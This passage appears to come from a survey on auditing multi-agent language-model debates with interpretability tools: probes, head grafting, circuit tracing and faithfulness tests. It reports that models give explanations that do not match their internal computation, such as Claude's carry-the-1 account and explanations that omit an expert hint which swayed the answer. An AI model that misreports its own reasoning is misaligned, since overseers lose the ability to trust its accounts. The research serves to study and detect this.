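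Ni and Zou strengthened the premise in the hidden state to test whether it could still produce the original answer. That answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. The difference was smaller on Qwen3.6-27B, at 19% against 9%, and strengthening the premise had no effect on Gemma and Llama. They picked the best-performing strength after seeing the results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

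The columns with the earlier answer hidden also show how much an agent's own first answer can matter. Hiding it made three of the models give in more often, and Qwen3.5-4B gave in 11 times as often. Llama gave in less often, which counts against the idea that it holds on to its views in a debate because it can see its first response. However, Llama's prompts here had a different format from the other models'.

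A low reading doesn't show that an agent has changed its mind, although a high reading is evidence that the premise is present. When a coordinator told agents what to state, the middle step almost disappeared from three of the four models, even though nobody had argued against it. An agent that is told its answer may never work out its own.

The readings also do not produce a better vote. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely and compared their stated answers with the answers that ranked highest internally. In the first round after the copies had read one another's responses, the stated answers were slightly more accurate than the internal ones in every model. On Qwen3.5-4B, for example, accuracy was 76% for the stated answers and 71% for the internal ones.

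### Finding the faulty step with a probe

Researchers can also inspect the internals of the model that reads a trace. Zheng and colleagues had small open models read failed runs from the Who&When benchmark and recorded the hidden state at the end of each step. They trained a probe to separate the steps that experts had blamed for the failure from the rest. On a new trace, they used the probe to score every step and picked the one with the highest score.

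With Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 47.62% of the short traces. Prompting the same model to find it worked in at most 14.29%, depending on the prompt. On the long traces, the figures were 28.57% and 7.14%. The probe's score on short traces is close to the 52.38% that the best commercial model reached by prompting.

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of failure, while the prompted model had none. A hidden state usually carries information about position, so the probe could have learned where errors tend to occur without detecting what was wrong. Qwen 0.5B is a weak model, yet its probe found 36.51% of the faulty steps in the short traces, which makes the positional explanation more plausible. Training a probe only on each step's position would show how much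 of the score position accounts for.

A second method, grafting, is meant to put the information into the model's own answer. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which takes in information from the text separately. Zheng and colleagues used the labelled traces to find "locator" heads, which tend to attend most to the faulty step. They also found "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model outputs. If most of the locator heads point to step 7 in a new trace, for example, the program adjusts the writer heads to make the model more likely to answer "7".

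Grafting raised Qwen 7B's score on short traces to 30.16%, about twice its best prompted score but well below the probe's. On Qwen 0.5B, grafting reached 38.10%, getting one more trace right than the probe. These gains show that the locators' votes are often right, but not that the model would have used them by itself, since the program supplies the missing connection.

Both methods need access to the model that reads the trace but not to the agents that wrote it, so an auditor could apply them to a debate between commercial models. But somebody has to label failed debates first, and experts often disagree about which step was faulty. The methods also output only a step number, which an auditor would still have to check by reading the trace.

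### How a model added two numbers

The bakery model's false account of carrying a 1 has a real counterpart. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed from the last digits that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

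To trace the routes, Lindsey and colleagues built a partial copy of the network out of 30 million "features", parts that each tend to respond to something a person can recognise. They followed the connections between active features and tested the result by changing features in the original model. In one test, Claude was completing the year in a journal reference, which involved the same last-digit sum. When they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

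Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the example shows only that a model can misdescribe a calculation it has already finished. Steps written before the answer may still affect it, because a model that writes "carry the 1" first can read that line and use it.

A model's written steps sometimes match its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Claude's written steps were faithful, and the researchers found features for the square root of 64 inside the network. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Their method captures only part of the computation, so the missing trace is weaker evidence than the features they found.

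### Does an explanation draw on the same computation?

The addition example raises the more general problem of how to tell whether a model's explanation has any connection to the process it describes. Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied this in *What Would Falsify It?* by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the expert. A model might still use the expert's opinion internally while writing an explanation that omits it.

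In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the hidden state that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Changing the hidden state along this direction affected the explanation more than a random change did. But in a stricter control, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent influence had nothing to do with what the expert had said. A fourth model passed a similar test on one measure, but the changes being compared were of different sizes. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the connection is "not established", though the results don't rule it out.

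Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, had more success by training the behaviour themselves. They taught Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one character cares about a washing machine's noise and price, but never trained it to describe those preferences. Partway through training, its choices matched the intended preferences well, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. That correlation later reached 0.83.

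They then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, one of each pair on the early version and the other on the late version. For every add-on, they scored how much each part contributed to the choices and to the descriptions. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

This suggests that an accurate description can rely on some of the same internal mechanisms as the behaviour it describes, and that researchers can detect this without reading the description. However, every accurate model used the late version and every inaccurate one used the early version, so the measure might reflect some other difference between the two versions. Numerical preferences are also much simpler than the reasons an agent gives in a debate.

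### What an auditor can use

The most immediate obstacle is access to the model. Lindsey and colleagues could inspect Claude's internals because they work for the company that makes it, but an outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't. The other experiments used open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well their results carry over to the largest models.

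The work is also slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. The median prompt in Batra and colleagues' debates had 1,668 tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing is still resource-intensive for long chains of thought.

The resulting explanations leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, which is a serious gap for debates because attention carries most of the influence between agents. They describe their notion of a feature as "fuzzy", so another team could divide the same computation into different parts and explain it differently.

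Many audits don't require inspecting the model's internals. Anyone can check the total in the coach problem, and a computer can verify a formal proof without any information about the system that wrote it. If an auditor only needs to know whether the answer is right, a checkable argument is better evidence than any amount of information about the network.

Inspecting the internals matters when the claim is about what caused a model's decision. Suppose several agents refuse a loan and write that the applicant's income was too low. Their figures may be correct and their argument sound even if they based the decision on the applicant's address. Checking the argument would not reveal this. Rerunning the debate with a different address might, without access to the weights, but someone has to suspect the address first. Internal methods could in principle find an influence that nobody thought to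 test and show how it affected the answer.

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for either kind of experiment. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that had most changed a model's chance of reaching its answer. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Even models trained for the task did poorly on solutions that ended in the right answer.

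The table sets the four questions about a written step against the methods an auditor could use.

| Question | Reading the trace | Replay | Source checks | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | Often enough, if the reader can do the check | Little help, since a wrong step may not change the outcome | Needed for facts that come from outside the trace | A probe may suggest which steps to read first |
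| Does its source support it? | Only if the trace includes the passage | No help | The main method | No help |
| Did it affect the answer? | Suggests which steps to test | The main method, with repeated runs and an unchanged comparison | Changing a fact in the source and re-running tests reliance on it | Knockout and patching can show the route of the influence |
| Does it describe the computation that took place? | Can expose a contradiction but can't confirm a match | Can count against a description if a change has the wrong effect | No help | The most direct evidence, but partial and rarely available for commercial models |
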